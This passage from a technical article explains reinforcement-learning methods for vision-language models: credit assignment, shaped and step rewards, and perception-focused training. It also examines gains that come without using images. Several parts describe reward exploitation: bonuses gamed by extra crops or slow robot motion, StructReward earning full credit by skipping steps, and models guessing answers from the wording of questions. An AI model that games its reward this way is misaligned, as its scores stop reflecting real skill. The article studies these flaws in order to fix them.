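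Agents' attempts sometimes provide such comparisons without extra sampling. GiGPO, which *Resolving Action Bottleneck* (2026) describes, finds states that recur across the attempts in a group and compares the actions taken there. If several attempts reach the same web page, for example, it can compare those that used the search box with those that scrolled. This is harder with camera images because two rarely match exactly.

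Training also has to divide an agent's credit among the tokens of each action. *VETTA* (2026) gives the example of a text-based household task in which an agent picks up a book and examines it under a lamp. The three turns receive advantages of 1.49, 2.35 and 1.88. Within the last turn, the word "desklamp" gets an extra 0.42, while in the turn before it, "from" loses 0.70. These adjustments average to zero over each turn, so they don't change how much credit the turn gets. *How Much, Then Where* (2026) warns that other methods can change a turn's credit by accident. If training averages over all tokens, for example, a 200-token action counts twice as much as an equally useful 100-token one.

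### Bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

The simplest way to give feedback before an attempt ends is to add a bonus for useful-looking steps, but this can change which behaviour earns the most. Suppose a model gets 1 for the right answer and 0.1 for each enlarged crop it requests. It earns 1.2 for answering correctly after two crops, but 2.0 for answering wrongly after 20.

In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed how to add bonuses without this risk. Their method, *potential-based shaping*, assigns a number $\Phi(s)$, the potential, to every state $s$ and rewards changes in it:

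$$r'_t = r_t + \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t).$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Over an attempt of $T$ steps, the discounted rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t r'_t = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t r_t + \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big(\gamma^{t+1}\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \gamma^t\Phi(s_t)\big) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t r_t + \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

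Every intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so they all cancel. If the potential is 0 at the end of every attempt, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. All attempts at a task start from the same state, so this term shifts every policy's return by the same amount and the best policy stays the best. A model can't increase its total shaping reward by requesting 20 crops, because the drop to 0 at the end cancels any potential it gained along the way.

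The step credits for the sales question are shaped rewards of this kind, with the chance of success as the potential and $\gamma = 1$. The faulty subtraction, for example, gets 0 + 0 − 0.90. A poor choice of potential may slow learning, but it doesn't change the goal.

Because of the same cancellation, shaping has no effect on ordinary GRPO. If GRPO adds up the shaped rewards of each attempt, every score in the group falls by $\Phi(s_0)$, so the advantages stay the same. Shaping can help only an algorithm that keeps the rewards of different steps separate.

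### Process reward models

A *process reward model* scores the intermediate steps of an attempt. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), such a model, trained on step-by-step labels, was better at picking the best of 500 solutions to a mathematics problem than models trained on outcomes. The experiment involved no reinforcement learning.

DeepSeek tried process reward models while developing DeepSeek-R1 but abandoned them. It reported in January 2025 that a step in general reasoning is hard to define, and that checking whether a step is correct is hard because automatic labels were unreliable and human labels don't scale. It also expected the policy to exploit any learned reward model, which would then need retraining. DeepSeek still considered process reward models useful for ranking finished responses, but not worth the extra computation in large-scale reinforcement learning.

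Claims about an image avoid some of these difficulties, because a model can check them against the image without judging the whole argument. Min, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models*, trained a model called Perceval to do this. It receives the image, the question and a response, and copies out any phrases that misdescribe the image. Its training examples came from responses by a smaller model, which Gemini 2.5 Pro had checked for errors. During reinforcement learning, the advantage of token $t$ in response $i$ becomes

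$$A'_{i,t} = A_i - \alpha\, m_{i,t}\,|A_i|,$$

where $m_{i,t}$ is 1 for tokens in a flagged phrase and 0 elsewhere. The main experiments used $\alpha = 0.1$. In the earlier group of eight with two successes, a misreading in a successful attempt would get +1.56 instead of +1.73, and one in a failed attempt −0.64 instead of −0.58. Training would still reinforce the first misreading, only slightly less. In the attempt that failed on the subtraction, Perceval would have no effect on the two correct readings, which would keep their −0.58.

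| Model and training | V* (small objects) | MathVision | ChartQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, before training | 60.7 | 21.4 | 83.1 |
| With GRPO | 80.1 | 23.4 | 83.3 |
| With GRPO and Perceval | 83.3 | 26.3 | 86.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, before training | 62.3 | 27.0 | 84.3 |
| With GRPO | 84.3 | 28.0 | 85.2 |
| With GRPO and Perceval | 86.4 | 30.9 | 84.4 |

V* has only 191 images, so Perceval's gains there amount to six more correct answers for the smaller model and four for the larger one. The improvement on MathVision is more interesting, because Min and colleagues used Perceval only on perception tasks and trained on mathematics with ordinary GRPO. They conclude that better perception carries over to mathematics. However, they report no variation between runs, and they give the smaller model's ChartQA score as 86.5 in the main results but 85.0 in a comparison of penalty strengths that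 used the same setting.

Perceval can lower scores if the penalty is too strong. With $\alpha = 0.3$, the smaller model scored 78.5 on V*, compared with 80.1 without Perceval. Min and colleagues suggest that the stronger penalty discourages harmless words inside the flagged phrases too much.

Li, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *StructReward*, avoid a learned judge during reinforcement learning. Each training problem comes with a reference solution whose steps have already been checked. The model must number its steps and box the result of each one, and a program matches these results in order against those in the reference. The share of the model's steps that match, $R_{\text{steps}}$, enters the total reward as follows:

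$$R = 0.10\,R_{\text{format}} + 0.25\,R_{\text{answer}} + 0.75\,R_{\text{answer}}\,R_{\text{steps}}\,(1 + 0.15\,R_{\text{consistent}}).$$

Here $R_{\text{consistent}}$ is 1 if the final step agrees with the stated answer. If the model reads 40 and 25 and answers 15, it scores 1.21. If it reads both bars five units too high, at 45 and 30, it still answers 15, but only one of its three results matches, so it scores 0.64. An ordinary verifier would score the two attempts equally.

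The formula has two weaknesses. A valid solution by a different route loses credit because its intermediate results aren't in the reference. A response that skips the readings and boxes the final 15 as its only step can earn the full 1.21, because the formula calculates the share over the model's own steps.

StructReward also gives no credit for reading the chart correctly when a later mistake makes the final answer wrong. The answer term and the step term are both 0 in that case, so the attempt that failed on the subtraction gets only the 0.10 for its format. GRPO again spreads a single reward over all the tokens in the response. StructReward improves the comparison between correct attempts, but it doesn't locate the mistake in a failed one.

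Li and colleagues report average gains of 3.6, 4.1 and 4.4 points over the 2-, 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL-Instruct on four tests. These gains can't be credited to the step reward, because the full recipe also includes fine-tuning on 5,000 examples and extra exercises in judging and correcting solutions, and the team didn't compare it with ordinary GRPO or remove only the step reward. Removing either kind of extra exercise lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's score by about 1 point.

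StructReward addresses DeepSeek's objections by requiring a fixed format and a checked reference for every problem, which limits the tasks it can cover. Perceval covers more tasks but is still a learned model. The StructReward runs made only 8,000 attempts each, less than a ten-thousandth of Beam's 100 million, so they are weak evidence of whether step rewards would be worthwhile at the scale DeepSeek had in mind.

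### Moving the same reward between tokens

Another approach keeps the outcome reward and changes only how it is divided among the tokens. Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026) do this in *ASTERISM* for questions about several images. They first checked 32,688 such questions from 19 public benchmarks and found that 24.2% could be answered from one image or from the question alone. A correct answer reached this way gets the same outcome reward as one that combines the images. They removed these questions and corrected or rewrote others to build the ASTERISM benchmark of 18,700 questions.

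Their training method, cross-image credit assignment (CICA), tests how much each token depends on having several images. After the model has written a response, CICA recalculates the probability of every token with only one image visible, for each image in turn. It then compares the probability under all the images with the highest probability under any single one:

$$\sigma_t = \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid \text{all images}) - \max_k \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid \text{image } k \text{ only}).$$

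Suppose a question includes the sales charts of two shops and asks which sold more in March. When the model writes the first shop's figure, one chart is enough to predict it, so $\sigma$ is near 0. When the model names the shop that sold more, the token might have a probability of 0.9 with both charts and 0.45 with only the more useful chart, which gives $\sigma = \log 2 = 0.69$. CICA turns these values into weights that average 1, then multiplies each token's advantage by its weight. Tokens that need several images therefore get a larger share of the reward or penalty.

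| ASTERISM score | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40.7 | 58.7 | 65.7 |
| GRPO | 41.7 | 57.8 | 66.7 |
| Best of four other methods | 43.6 | 59.0 | 67.1 |
| CICA | 46.7 | 61.3 | 70.6 |

All the methods used the same 49,105 training questions and the same accuracy reward. To test whether the weights mattered, Cho and colleagues shuffled them among the tokens, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score fell to 41.3, slightly below GRPO. Using no images as the comparison for each token, instead of the best single image, gave 44.4. These results are much better evidence for finer credit assignment than the StructReward results, because only the division of the reward changed. The extra calculations take about 9% of a training step and require no new attempts.

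CICA measures whether a token depends on several images, not whether the token is right. If the model compares two charts correctly and then makes an arithmetic slip, the correct comparison gets a larger penalty than under GRPO. This doesn't seem to do much harm on average, since leaving failed attempts unweighted lowered the score from 46.7 to 44.1. With only one image, $\sigma$ is always 0 and the method reduces to GRPO, so it can't help with the original sales question.

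### A progress score from a general model

*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) obtains step rewards from an existing model without training it for the purpose. The model rates an attempt on a 20-level scale, and the score is the average of all the levels, weighted by the model's probability for each, rather than the single most probable level. If the model gives 14 a probability of 0.6 and 15 a probability of 0.4, the score is 14.4. Ordinary ratings tied in 26.7% of comparisons between attempts at command-line tasks, while the averaged ones never did.

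They tested these scores in two kinds of reinforcement learning.

| | Robot task | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained | π0, a vision-language-action model | Qwen3-8B, on text only |
| Algorithm | Soft Actor-Critic, which trains a critic on stored steps | GRPO |
| Verifier | Qwen 3.6 35B | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| Extra reward | A progress score along the attempt | One score for the whole response |
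| Weight of the extra reward | 1 | 0.1 |
| Reduction in steps to reach the same success rate | 1.8 times fewer environment steps | 1.1 times fewer training updates |

The robot result comes from one simulated task with a ketchup bottle, run with five random seeds. The final success rate rose from 69% to 76%. The mathematics result is an average over three seeds.

The experiments differ in too many ways to isolate one cause, but the most likely explanation is that only the robot experiment assigned credit within an attempt. A progress score that rises when the gripper reaches the bottle gives the critic information about that moment, and the algorithm can reuse the stored steps many times. In the mathematics experiment, the verifier compared whole responses and GRPO spread each result over every token. This approach can rank two wrong solutions but can't identify where either went wrong.

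The low weight on the verifier's score may also have limited the gain in mathematics. When a group contains both right and wrong answers, correctness mostly determines the total score. When all the answers are wrong and equally well formatted, only the verifier's score varies, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels the low weight. The benefit therefore depends on how often every attempt in a group fails.

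The robot's progress reward adds the progress score itself at each step, $r_t + \lambda\rho_t$, instead of the change in the score, so it isn't potential-based. With $\lambda = 1$ and no discounting, a successful attempt with an average progress score of 0.5 would earn a bonus of 25 if it took 50 steps and 50 if it took 100, so the robot could earn more by working slowly. By default, Kwok and colleagues add the bonus only to successful attempts, which removes the incentive to hover near the goal without finishing. The higher final success rate suggests that the remaining incentive to work slowly did little harm on this task, but it could do more harm on a longer one. Rewarding $\gamma\rho_{t+1} - \rho_t$, with $\rho$ set to 0 at the end, would remove that incentive.

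The factors of 1.8 and 1.1 also measure different things, simulator steps and model updates. Neither includes the verifier's computation, which for the robot meant using a 35-billion-parameter model to score ten frames of every relabelled attempt three times.

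## Does rewarding correct answers teach a model to use the image?

A model can score higher on questions about images without getting better at reading the images. It might reason better from what it already perceives, or guess better from the wording of the question. Neither an outcome reward nor a benchmark that scores only final answers can distinguish these improvements from better image reading.

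### Right answers from wrong readings

In *Perception-R1* (not Yu and colleagues' method of the same name), Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained two vision-language models on Geometry3K, a set of geometry problems with diagrams, and rewarded only the final answer and its format. They then examined the trained models' failures on two other benchmarks, 50 from MathVista and 25 from MathVerse. Misreading the diagram caused 72% of the examined failures on MathVista and 68% on MathVerse for Qwen2-VL-7B, and 78% and 76% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

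These figures show what still limits the models, but not whether training improved their perception. The share of perception errors would rise whether training fixed only reasoning errors or also improved perception, but more slowly. The team therefore had people check each model's responses to the same 50 MathVista problems before and after training.

| Out of 50 problems | Right answers | Correct readings | Right answers from wrong readings |
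|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B, before training | 19 | 19 | 4 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, after training | 28 | 23 | 5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, before training | 30 | 22 | 11 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, after training | 38 | 24 | 15 |

Qwen2-VL-7B gained nine right answers but only four correct readings, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B gained eight and two. Xiao and colleagues tested the change in readings with McNemar's test, which counts only the problems where a reading changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong. Qwen2-VL-7B had six of these, and five were improvements. If both directions were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur with probability $2(1+6)/2^6 = 0.22$. Qwen2.5-VL-7B also had six, of which four were improvements, which gives a probability of 0.69.

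Neither result is statistically significant, but the test had little chance of detecting an effect. With only six changed cases, even a five-to-one split isn't enough, and all six would have to change in the same direction for the p-value to fall below the usual threshold of 0.05. Qwen2-VL-7B's correct readings rose from 38% to 46%, which would be a useful gain if it is real.

In one of the problems, both the untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B and the trained model misread the figure but gave the correct answer, so both would get full credit for it. A line 16 units long divides a right triangle into two smaller ones, and the task is to find a side $y$, which is $\sqrt{16^2+32^2} = 16\sqrt5$. The untrained model took the other two sides to be 8 and 16, calculated $8\sqrt5$, and then chose $16\sqrt5$ from the four options. The trained model made the same misreading, changed its answer several times, and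 finally wrote that $\sqrt{320}$ equals $16\sqrt5$, although it equals $8\sqrt5$.

The reward still favours correct readings on average. Before training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered correctly in 19 of the 22 cases where it read the diagram correctly, and in 11 of the 28 where it didn't. But because 39% of misreadings still led to correct answers, the reward often reinforces them. *On Asymmetric Optimization of Reasoning and Perception in Vision-Language Model Post-Training* (2026) argues more generally that reinforcement learning improves perception less than reasoning because the outcome depends more closely on the reasoning. Developers could check for the problem before training by measuring how well the reward correlates with correct perception.

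*Perception or Reasoning?* (2026) reports a pattern that fits this account. Across several models and training algorithms, reinforcement learning produced smaller gains on benchmarks where a model had more room to improve in perception. This is a correlation, but it covers many more cases than the 50 problems Xiao and colleagues checked by hand.

### Rewarding the reading as well as the answer

Xiao and colleagues' remedy is to reward correct descriptions of the image. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro solve the Geometry3K problems, kept the 1,442 solutions with correct answers, and had a text-only model extract short facts about each diagram, such as "GE = 10". During training, another text-only model checks which of these facts appear in each response. The share that do is the perception reward:

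$$R = \alpha R_{\text{format}} + \beta R_{\text{answer}} + \gamma R_{\text{perception}} + R_{\text{repetition}}.$$

The last term penalises repetition, which the perception reward would otherwise encourage. For the sales question, the facts would be that March is 40 and January is 25. An attempt that reads both correctly but subtracts incorrectly would earn the full perception reward. One that misreads them as 45 and 30 would earn none, even though it still answers 15. Unlike the process reward models described earlier, this method produces a single total, which GRPO applies to the whole response.

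| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Average of eight benchmarks | MathVerse, question inside the image | MMMU-Pro, question inside the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.4 | 42.2 | 33.8 |
| GRPO | 50.6 | 47.1 | 37.1 |
| GRPO with the perception reward and repetition penalty | 53.0 | 50.1 | 40.3 |

With the repetition penalty but no perception reward, the average was 51.7, so the perception reward accounts for about 1.3 of the 2.4 points gained over GRPO. Its weight $\gamma$ had little effect, with averages between 52.5 and 53.0 for any value from 0.1 to 0.9. This is probably because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which cancels the weight whenever the other rewards are tied.

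On the 50 problems checked by hand, correct readings rose from 22 with the untrained model to 30 with the new method, with ten problems improving and two getting worse ($p = 0.04$). The comparison with ordinary GRPO, which reached 24, is more useful, but Xiao and colleagues don't test that difference.

Two checks make another possible explanation less likely, that the model learned Gemini's reasoning through the extracted facts. Fine-tuning directly on Gemini's solutions lowered the average to 44.1, below the untrained model. Of 99 extracted facts the team examined, 82% could come only from the diagram and 10% required some reasoning. The facts may still help by showing the model which parts of a diagram matter.

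### Training without the images

A direct way to test whether a model learns from images is to remove them during training. In *Same Reward, Different Skills*, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on Geometry3K under four conditions: with the real diagrams, model-written captions, no images, or plain grey canvases. They then tested every version with the real diagrams and with grey canvases. Before this training, the model scored 0.175 with the diagrams and 0.090 with the canvases.

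| Training condition | Gain, tested with real diagrams | Share of the real-diagram gain | Gain, tested with grey canvases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real diagram | +0.238 | 100% | +0.019 |
| Caption | +0.171 | 72% | +0.024 |
| No image | +0.137 | 57% | +0.015 |
| Grey canvas | +0.125 | 52% | +0.014 |

A model trained on grey canvases improved about half as much as one trained on the actual diagrams. For the 7-billion-parameter version, the figure was 78% (95% interval 64% to 92%), with 116 extra correct answers after training on grey canvases and 149 after training on diagrams. Ye and colleagues call these improvements without diagrams *blind gains*.

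In the last column, the blind gains almost disappear without the real diagrams at test time. The model uses the diagram to answer, but it learned from something other than the diagrams in training. For example, it might have become better at choosing a theorem to apply to lengths it could already read.

Better formatting explains only part of the improvement. On the 497 questions where the untrained model already gave an answer the verifier could extract, training on grey canvases still recovered 51% of the gain from training on real diagrams. Like the experiments in *Spurious Rewards*, this result shows that a large increase in score can come from something other than the information training was supposed to provide.

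*SeePhys Pro* (2026) found blind gains in physics too, and explains how a model can earn reward for answering questions about diagrams it can't see. Even when a question can't be answered without its image, a collection of questions has patterns in its wording, answer options, formulas and typical answer ranges. Training can reinforce guesses that exploit these patterns. Deleting more of the training text shrank the blind gains, as this explanation predicts.

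The same problem affects benchmarks. On the multiple-choice part of MathVerse, the untrained 3-billion-parameter model kept 85% of its accuracy when Ye and colleagues removed the images. On BLINK, a test of visual perception, it kept 83%. The two look equally answerable without images, but guessing inflates both figures. The team therefore subtracts the accuracy expected by chance, $c$:

$$\rho_{\text{blind}} = \frac{a_{\text{blind}} - c}{a_{\text{image}} - c}.$$

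On MathVerse, the model scored 0.465 with images and 0.394 without them. Chance was 0.260, so the model kept about 66% of its above-chance accuracy without images. On BLINK, it kept only 27%. A gain on BLINK is therefore much better evidence that a model is using images than the same gain on MathVerse.

### Which visual skills improve, and which decline

Ye and colleagues next separated three skills, using plots of labelled points:

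- *Cued readout*: an arrow marks a point, and the model reads its value.
- *Find-and-bind*: the question names a point, and the model has to locate it and read its coordinates.
- *Discovery*: the question gives only a relation, such as "the point with the smallest y-coordinate", and the model has to work out which point this is before reading it.

To test the first two, they made pairs of images that share a question but differ in one fact that changes the right answer. The model gets credit only if it answers both correctly. A model that ignores the image gives the same answer twice, so it scores zero.

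Training the smaller model on Geometry3K with real diagrams raised its score on cued readout, which tests reading marked values, by 0.143. Training it with grey canvases instead raised the score by 0.138, so the model improved almost as much without seeing the diagrams. Its score on find-and-bind, which requires finding a named point, changed little, rising by 0.018 with real diagrams and falling by 0.028 with grey canvases. The 7-billion-parameter model improved slightly on find-and-bind with real diagrams, by 0.035, so the result depends on the model.

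Longer training made the smaller model worse at finding points. In two runs of 400 steps with real diagrams, its Geometry3K score rose well above its starting level, while its find-and-bind accuracy fell below where it had started.

| Training steps | Geometry3K, runs 1 and 2 | Find-and-bind, runs 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.175, 0.175 | 0.455, 0.455 |
| 100 | 0.431, 0.428 | 0.477, 0.465 |
| 200 | 0.483, 0.496 | 0.450, 0.447 |
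| 400 | 0.436, 0.453 | 0.407, 0.413 |

A developer who looked only at the benchmark would choose the model from step 200, by which time find-and-bind had already lost its early gain. The benchmark score also doesn't show how many individual answers changed. In the first run, the number of correct answers rose by only three between steps 100 and 400, but 137 of the 601 answers switched from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

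These runs were longer than the earlier ones, and they also trained the vision encoder, used unfiltered problems and included a format reward. Ye and colleagues say they can't attribute the decline to any one of these changes.

Some of the errors can't come from the training images. Three models trained separately on grey canvases each failed 45 to 51 of the pairs that the untrained model had solved, mostly the same ones. Of 40 individual images that all three got wrong, they gave the same wrong answer on 39. The most common shared error was answering 1 instead of −1. Models trained on real diagrams often made the same mistakes, which suggests that training strengthens a tendency toward certain answers whatever the images show.

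### Tasks that require looking

If a model can earn the reward without the image, one remedy is to change the tasks. Ye and colleagues propose two conditions for a good training task. The model must need the image to answer correctly (*visual necessity*), and it must sometimes succeed and sometimes fail, so that GRPO's groups contain both correct and incorrect answers. They measure visual necessity by having the untrained model answer each question 16 times with the image and 16 times without it, then taking the difference between the two success rates.

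They built plots that meet both conditions. One has eight labelled points, and the question is "Consider the point with the smallest y-coordinate. What is its x-coordinate?" The lowest point is K8, at (−1, −1), so the answer is −1. In the plot's twin, K8 is at (6, −1). It is still the lowest point, but the answer is 6.

| | Original plot | Twin |
|---|---|---|
| Position of K8 | (−1, −1) | (6, −1) |
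| Lowest point | K8 | K8 |
| Right answer | −1 | 6 |
| Score for a model that always answers −1 | 1 | 0 |

If a model can't see the plots, its answer probabilities must be the same for both. If it answers −1 with probability $a$ and 6 with probability $b$, its average score over the pair is $(a+b)/2$, which can't exceed one half. Reaching one half would require knowing which pair it was given, but the same question wording appears with many other plots. Their coordinates take 14 possible values, so a fixed guess would be right only about 7% of the time. Without images, the untrained model was right in 0.3% of its attempts.

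Other pairs change which point is lowest, or change the picture without changing the answer. The model therefore has to respond to relevant changes and ignore the rest. The training set had 2,880 questions on plots with 8 or 12 points. Half asked for a coordinate and half only for the label of the correct point.

Ye and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on these questions with ordinary GRPO and tested it on plots with 20 points. Discovery accuracy rose from 0.425 to 0.740 by step 30 and 0.875 by step 100. Accuracy also rose on two types of question the model was not trained on, from 0.610 to 0.890 on cued readout and from 0.620 to 0.950 on find-and-bind.

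They then repeated the first 30 steps under two other conditions. One replaced the training images with grey canvases. The other kept the images but added to each prompt a caption written by a larger model that had not seen the questions. The untrained model could answer about half of the coordinate questions from the caption alone.

| Average of three runs, 30 steps | Training answers correct at the end | Discovery accuracy, real images only |
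|---|---|---|
| Untrained | | 0.425 |
| Grey canvases | 2% to 5% | 0.395 |
| Images with captions | 97% to 99% | 0.545 |
| Images | 97% to 99% | 0.748 |

The grey-canvas result is weak evidence by itself, because a model that is almost never right gets almost no training signal and would learn little whatever the reason for its failures. The caption result is stronger evidence, because that model ended training with as many correct answers as the one trained on images alone. Its discovery accuracy still rose by only 0.120, compared with 0.323 without captions, so the model learns much less about finding the answer in the image when a caption often gives it.

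The vision encoder and projector stayed frozen, so the language model received the same visual tokens for an image before and after training. It must have learned to use the information in those tokens better. *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion using *probes*, small classifiers that test what information a model's internal values contain. During reinforcement learning, probe accuracy stayed about the same on the vision encoder but rose on the middle and final layers of the language model.

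### How far the new skill carries

Training only on coordinate plots made the model worse at ordinary questions, so Ye and colleagues mixed the plots with ViRL39K, a general set of visual reasoning questions. They kept the total amount of training the same.

| Share of plots in training | Discovery gain, 20 points | Accuracy on held-out ViRL39K questions |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | | 0.509 |
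| None | −0.010 | 0.548 |
| One third | +0.275 | 0.519 |
| Two thirds | +0.270 | 0.522 |
| All | +0.330 | 0.419 |

One third was enough for more than 80% of the discovery gain. The model's accuracy on ordinary questions stayed slightly above its starting level, but it missed most of the improvement that ordinary training would have brought. Each row comes from a single run, so the small difference between one third and two thirds is probably noise.

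The skill also carried over to a separate find-and-bind test that Ye and colleagues had built before the training set. Accuracy on that test rose from 0.768 to 0.948, but it also uses coordinate plots. On tests with other visual formats, including tables, the gains were at most 0.053.

Ye and colleagues present the plots as a deliberately simple test bed, and name other visual formats and natural images as the next step. A program can generate a plot and a twin that differs in exactly one fact, with the correct answers known. It would be much harder to change only one relevant fact in a photograph of a kitchen, or to be sure that a model couldn't guess the answer from ordinary knowledge of kitchens.

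### Changing the training objective

Developers can also encourage a model to use images without building new tasks. *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) keeps the usual reward and adds a term for how much the model's output probabilities change when part of the image is hidden. In outline, the objective is

$$J = J_{\text{GRPO}} + \gamma\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid \text{image}, q)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(y \mid \text{masked image}, q)\big),$$

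where $q$ is the question and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures the difference between two probability distributions. A model that guesses from the question gives nearly the same output either way, so it gains little from the new term.

The term measures dependence on the image, not accuracy. Suppose the model correctly reads the March bar as 40 with probability 0.8 when it can see the chart and 0.1 when it can't. If it misread the bar as 45 with the same two probabilities, the term would be just as large. The outcome reward is still needed to distinguish the right reading from the wrong one, so the method should help most when a model can read an image but tends not to use it.

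*Structured Role-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning* (2026) gives more credit to tokens that describe the image if they depend on visual evidence, and judges reasoning tokens by whether the description supports them. *On Asymmetric Optimization* adds a perception reward from a stronger model. This improved Qwen3-VL-2B's score on MathVerse problems that put most of the information in the diagram.

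Lu and colleagues argue that better perception isn't enough, because a model may read an image correctly and then fail to use what it read. Their method shows the model complete solutions that connect the two steps. In each group of eight attempts, seven come from the model and one comes from the larger Qwen2.5-VL-32B. Training uses the larger model's attempt only if its answer is right, and gives more weight to tokens that the smaller model would have considered unlikely:

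$$w_t = \sigma(\beta \tilde\Delta_t).$$

Here $\tilde\Delta_t$ is the gap between the two models' log-probabilities for token $t$, standardised within the attempt, and $\sigma$ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. With $\beta = 5$, a token one standard deviation above the average gap gets a weight of 0.99, and one the same distance below gets 0.01. The weighting is therefore almost all-or-nothing, and tokens the smaller model would already have written get almost no weight.

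Training also multiplies each token's update by the ratio of the smaller model's probability to the larger model's, to correct for the attempt having come from the larger model. If the larger model gives a token a probability of 0.9 and the smaller one gives it 0.09, the ratio is 0.1, so this correction shrinks the updates that the weights are meant to emphasise.

The method raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average on five benchmarks from 57.2 to 58.5 with GRPO, and from 56.9 to 59.5 with DAPO. Adding the larger model's attempts without the token weights gave 57.0 under GRPO, no better than leaving them out. The gains are also sensitive to $\beta$, with values of 13, 14 and 15 giving 58.5, 59.5 and 57.9 under DAPO. Lu and colleagues chose the best value using the same benchmarks on which they report results, so the true gain is probably smaller.

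These results also don't show that the model got better at using its readings, because imitating a stronger model could improve either its perception or its mathematics. Better perception may explain part of the improvement. HallusionBench is the only one of the five benchmarks that Lu and colleagues class as a perception benchmark, and the score on it rose from 69.8 to 72.0 with GRPO and from 67.9 to 71.3 with DAPO.

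### When visual training raises text scores

Training on images may also improve a model's work with text. *Kimi K2.5* reports that Moonshot AI's model sometimes ignored images after fine-tuning on text alone. The company then used reinforcement learning to train it on counting and locating objects, reading charts and documents, and solving science problems selected to require the image. The model's scores on three text-only benchmarks also rose.

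| Text-only benchmark | Before visual training | After visual training |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 84.7% | 86.4% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 84.3% | 86.4% |
| LongBench v2 (long documents) | 56.7% | 58.9% |

The gain on GPQA-Diamond amounts to about four of its 198 questions. The gain on MMLU-Pro is smaller but harder to attribute to chance, because that benchmark has about 12,000 questions. The company suggests that visual training made the model less uncertain on text tasks that resemble visual ones, such as counting and extracting structured information.

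The comparison is only between the model before and after training, so the images may not have caused the improvement. Many of the tasks also gave the model practice in reasoning, and any further reinforcement learning might have raised the text scores. Blind gains make this a serious possibility. Filtering out problems that the model can solve without the image doesn't rule it out, since the remaining problems can still contain patterns that help a model guess.

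Two more training runs could distinguish between these explanations. One would use the same tasks but replace the images with grey canvases, and the other would use the same amount of compute on text-only tasks. If the images matter, both runs should raise the text scores by less than the original training did. If practice in reasoning is enough, the text-only run should raise them by at least as much.

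### Telling the explanations apart

*What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (2026) names three possible sources of a higher score: better reasoning from the same visual input, better use of the visual information the model already has, and a better visual representation. Better guessing from the text is a fourth possible source, and each would produce a different pattern of results. The paper found that benchmark scores rose from one training stage to the next, while separate measures of vision and reasoning did not rise steadily.

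| Source of the gain | Does it remain after training on grey canvases? | Does it remain with the vision encoder frozen? | Does it remain without the image at test time? | Do readings improve? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better guesses from the text | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Better reasoning from the same readings | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Better use of the visual tokens | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| A better vision encoder | No | No | No | Yes |

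The Geometry3K results fit the second row best. About half of the smaller model's gain remained after training on grey canvases, and almost none remained without the image at test time. The coordinate-plot results fit the third row, since readings improved with the encoder frozen, but only when the model trained on real images.

The other half of the Geometry3K gain could come from learning to read diagrams, or from having more successful reasoning to learn from, since the model answers correctly more often when it has real diagrams. Training on captions, which supply some of the same facts without the image, closed about two fifths of the gap between grey canvases and real diagrams. The captions came from a small model and must have contained errors. Training on complete and correct descriptions would show how much of the remaining gap requires the image itself.

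Giving models correct descriptions of the diagrams could also test Lu and colleagues' claim that models fail to use what they read. If a model still answers incorrectly when the prompt describes the diagram correctly, perception isn't the cause. Such failures seem rare in geometry, based on the counts from Xiao and colleagues. After ordinary training on outcomes, one model read the diagram correctly in 23 of the 50 problems and answered all 23 correctly, while the other read it correctly in 24 and answered one of those incorrectly. But in the larger sample of failures, between 22% and 32% had a cause other than perception, so the problem may be more common on harder questions.

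## What does it cost to judge an attempt?

A rule can score an answer in almost no time. In *OmniVerifier-M1*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that calculating the overlap between two boxes took 0.021 milliseconds. A 4-billion-parameter model took 20.2 milliseconds to compare two short written explanations, nearly a thousand times as long.

Rules aren't enough to judge an attempt when a task has too many acceptable results to list, or when the result isn't in the answer. A video can have thousands of correct descriptions. An agent that edits a presentation leaves its result in a file, and a robot leaves its result on a table. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (Jiang, 2026) sorts tasks by how many attempts a developer can run and how reliable the feedback can be. Visual reasoning allows many attempts and reliable feedback. Image generation has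 unreliable feedback, computer use allows fewer attempts, and physical robot tasks have both problems unless a simulator replaces the robot.

Developers have several substitutes for a simple rule, and they often combine them.

| Judge | What it must see | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted check | The final state, such as a saved file or a simulator's object positions | Writing a script for each task |
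| Person | The result, and often the whole attempt | Minutes of attention per attempt |
| General model | The task, plus screenshots or video frames | Tokens or fees for every attempt |
| Trained verifier | Usually the same as a general model | Labelled examples, then little per attempt |
| Written rubric, applied by a person or model | Whatever its criteria mention | Expert time to write and revise it |

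### Scripts and people

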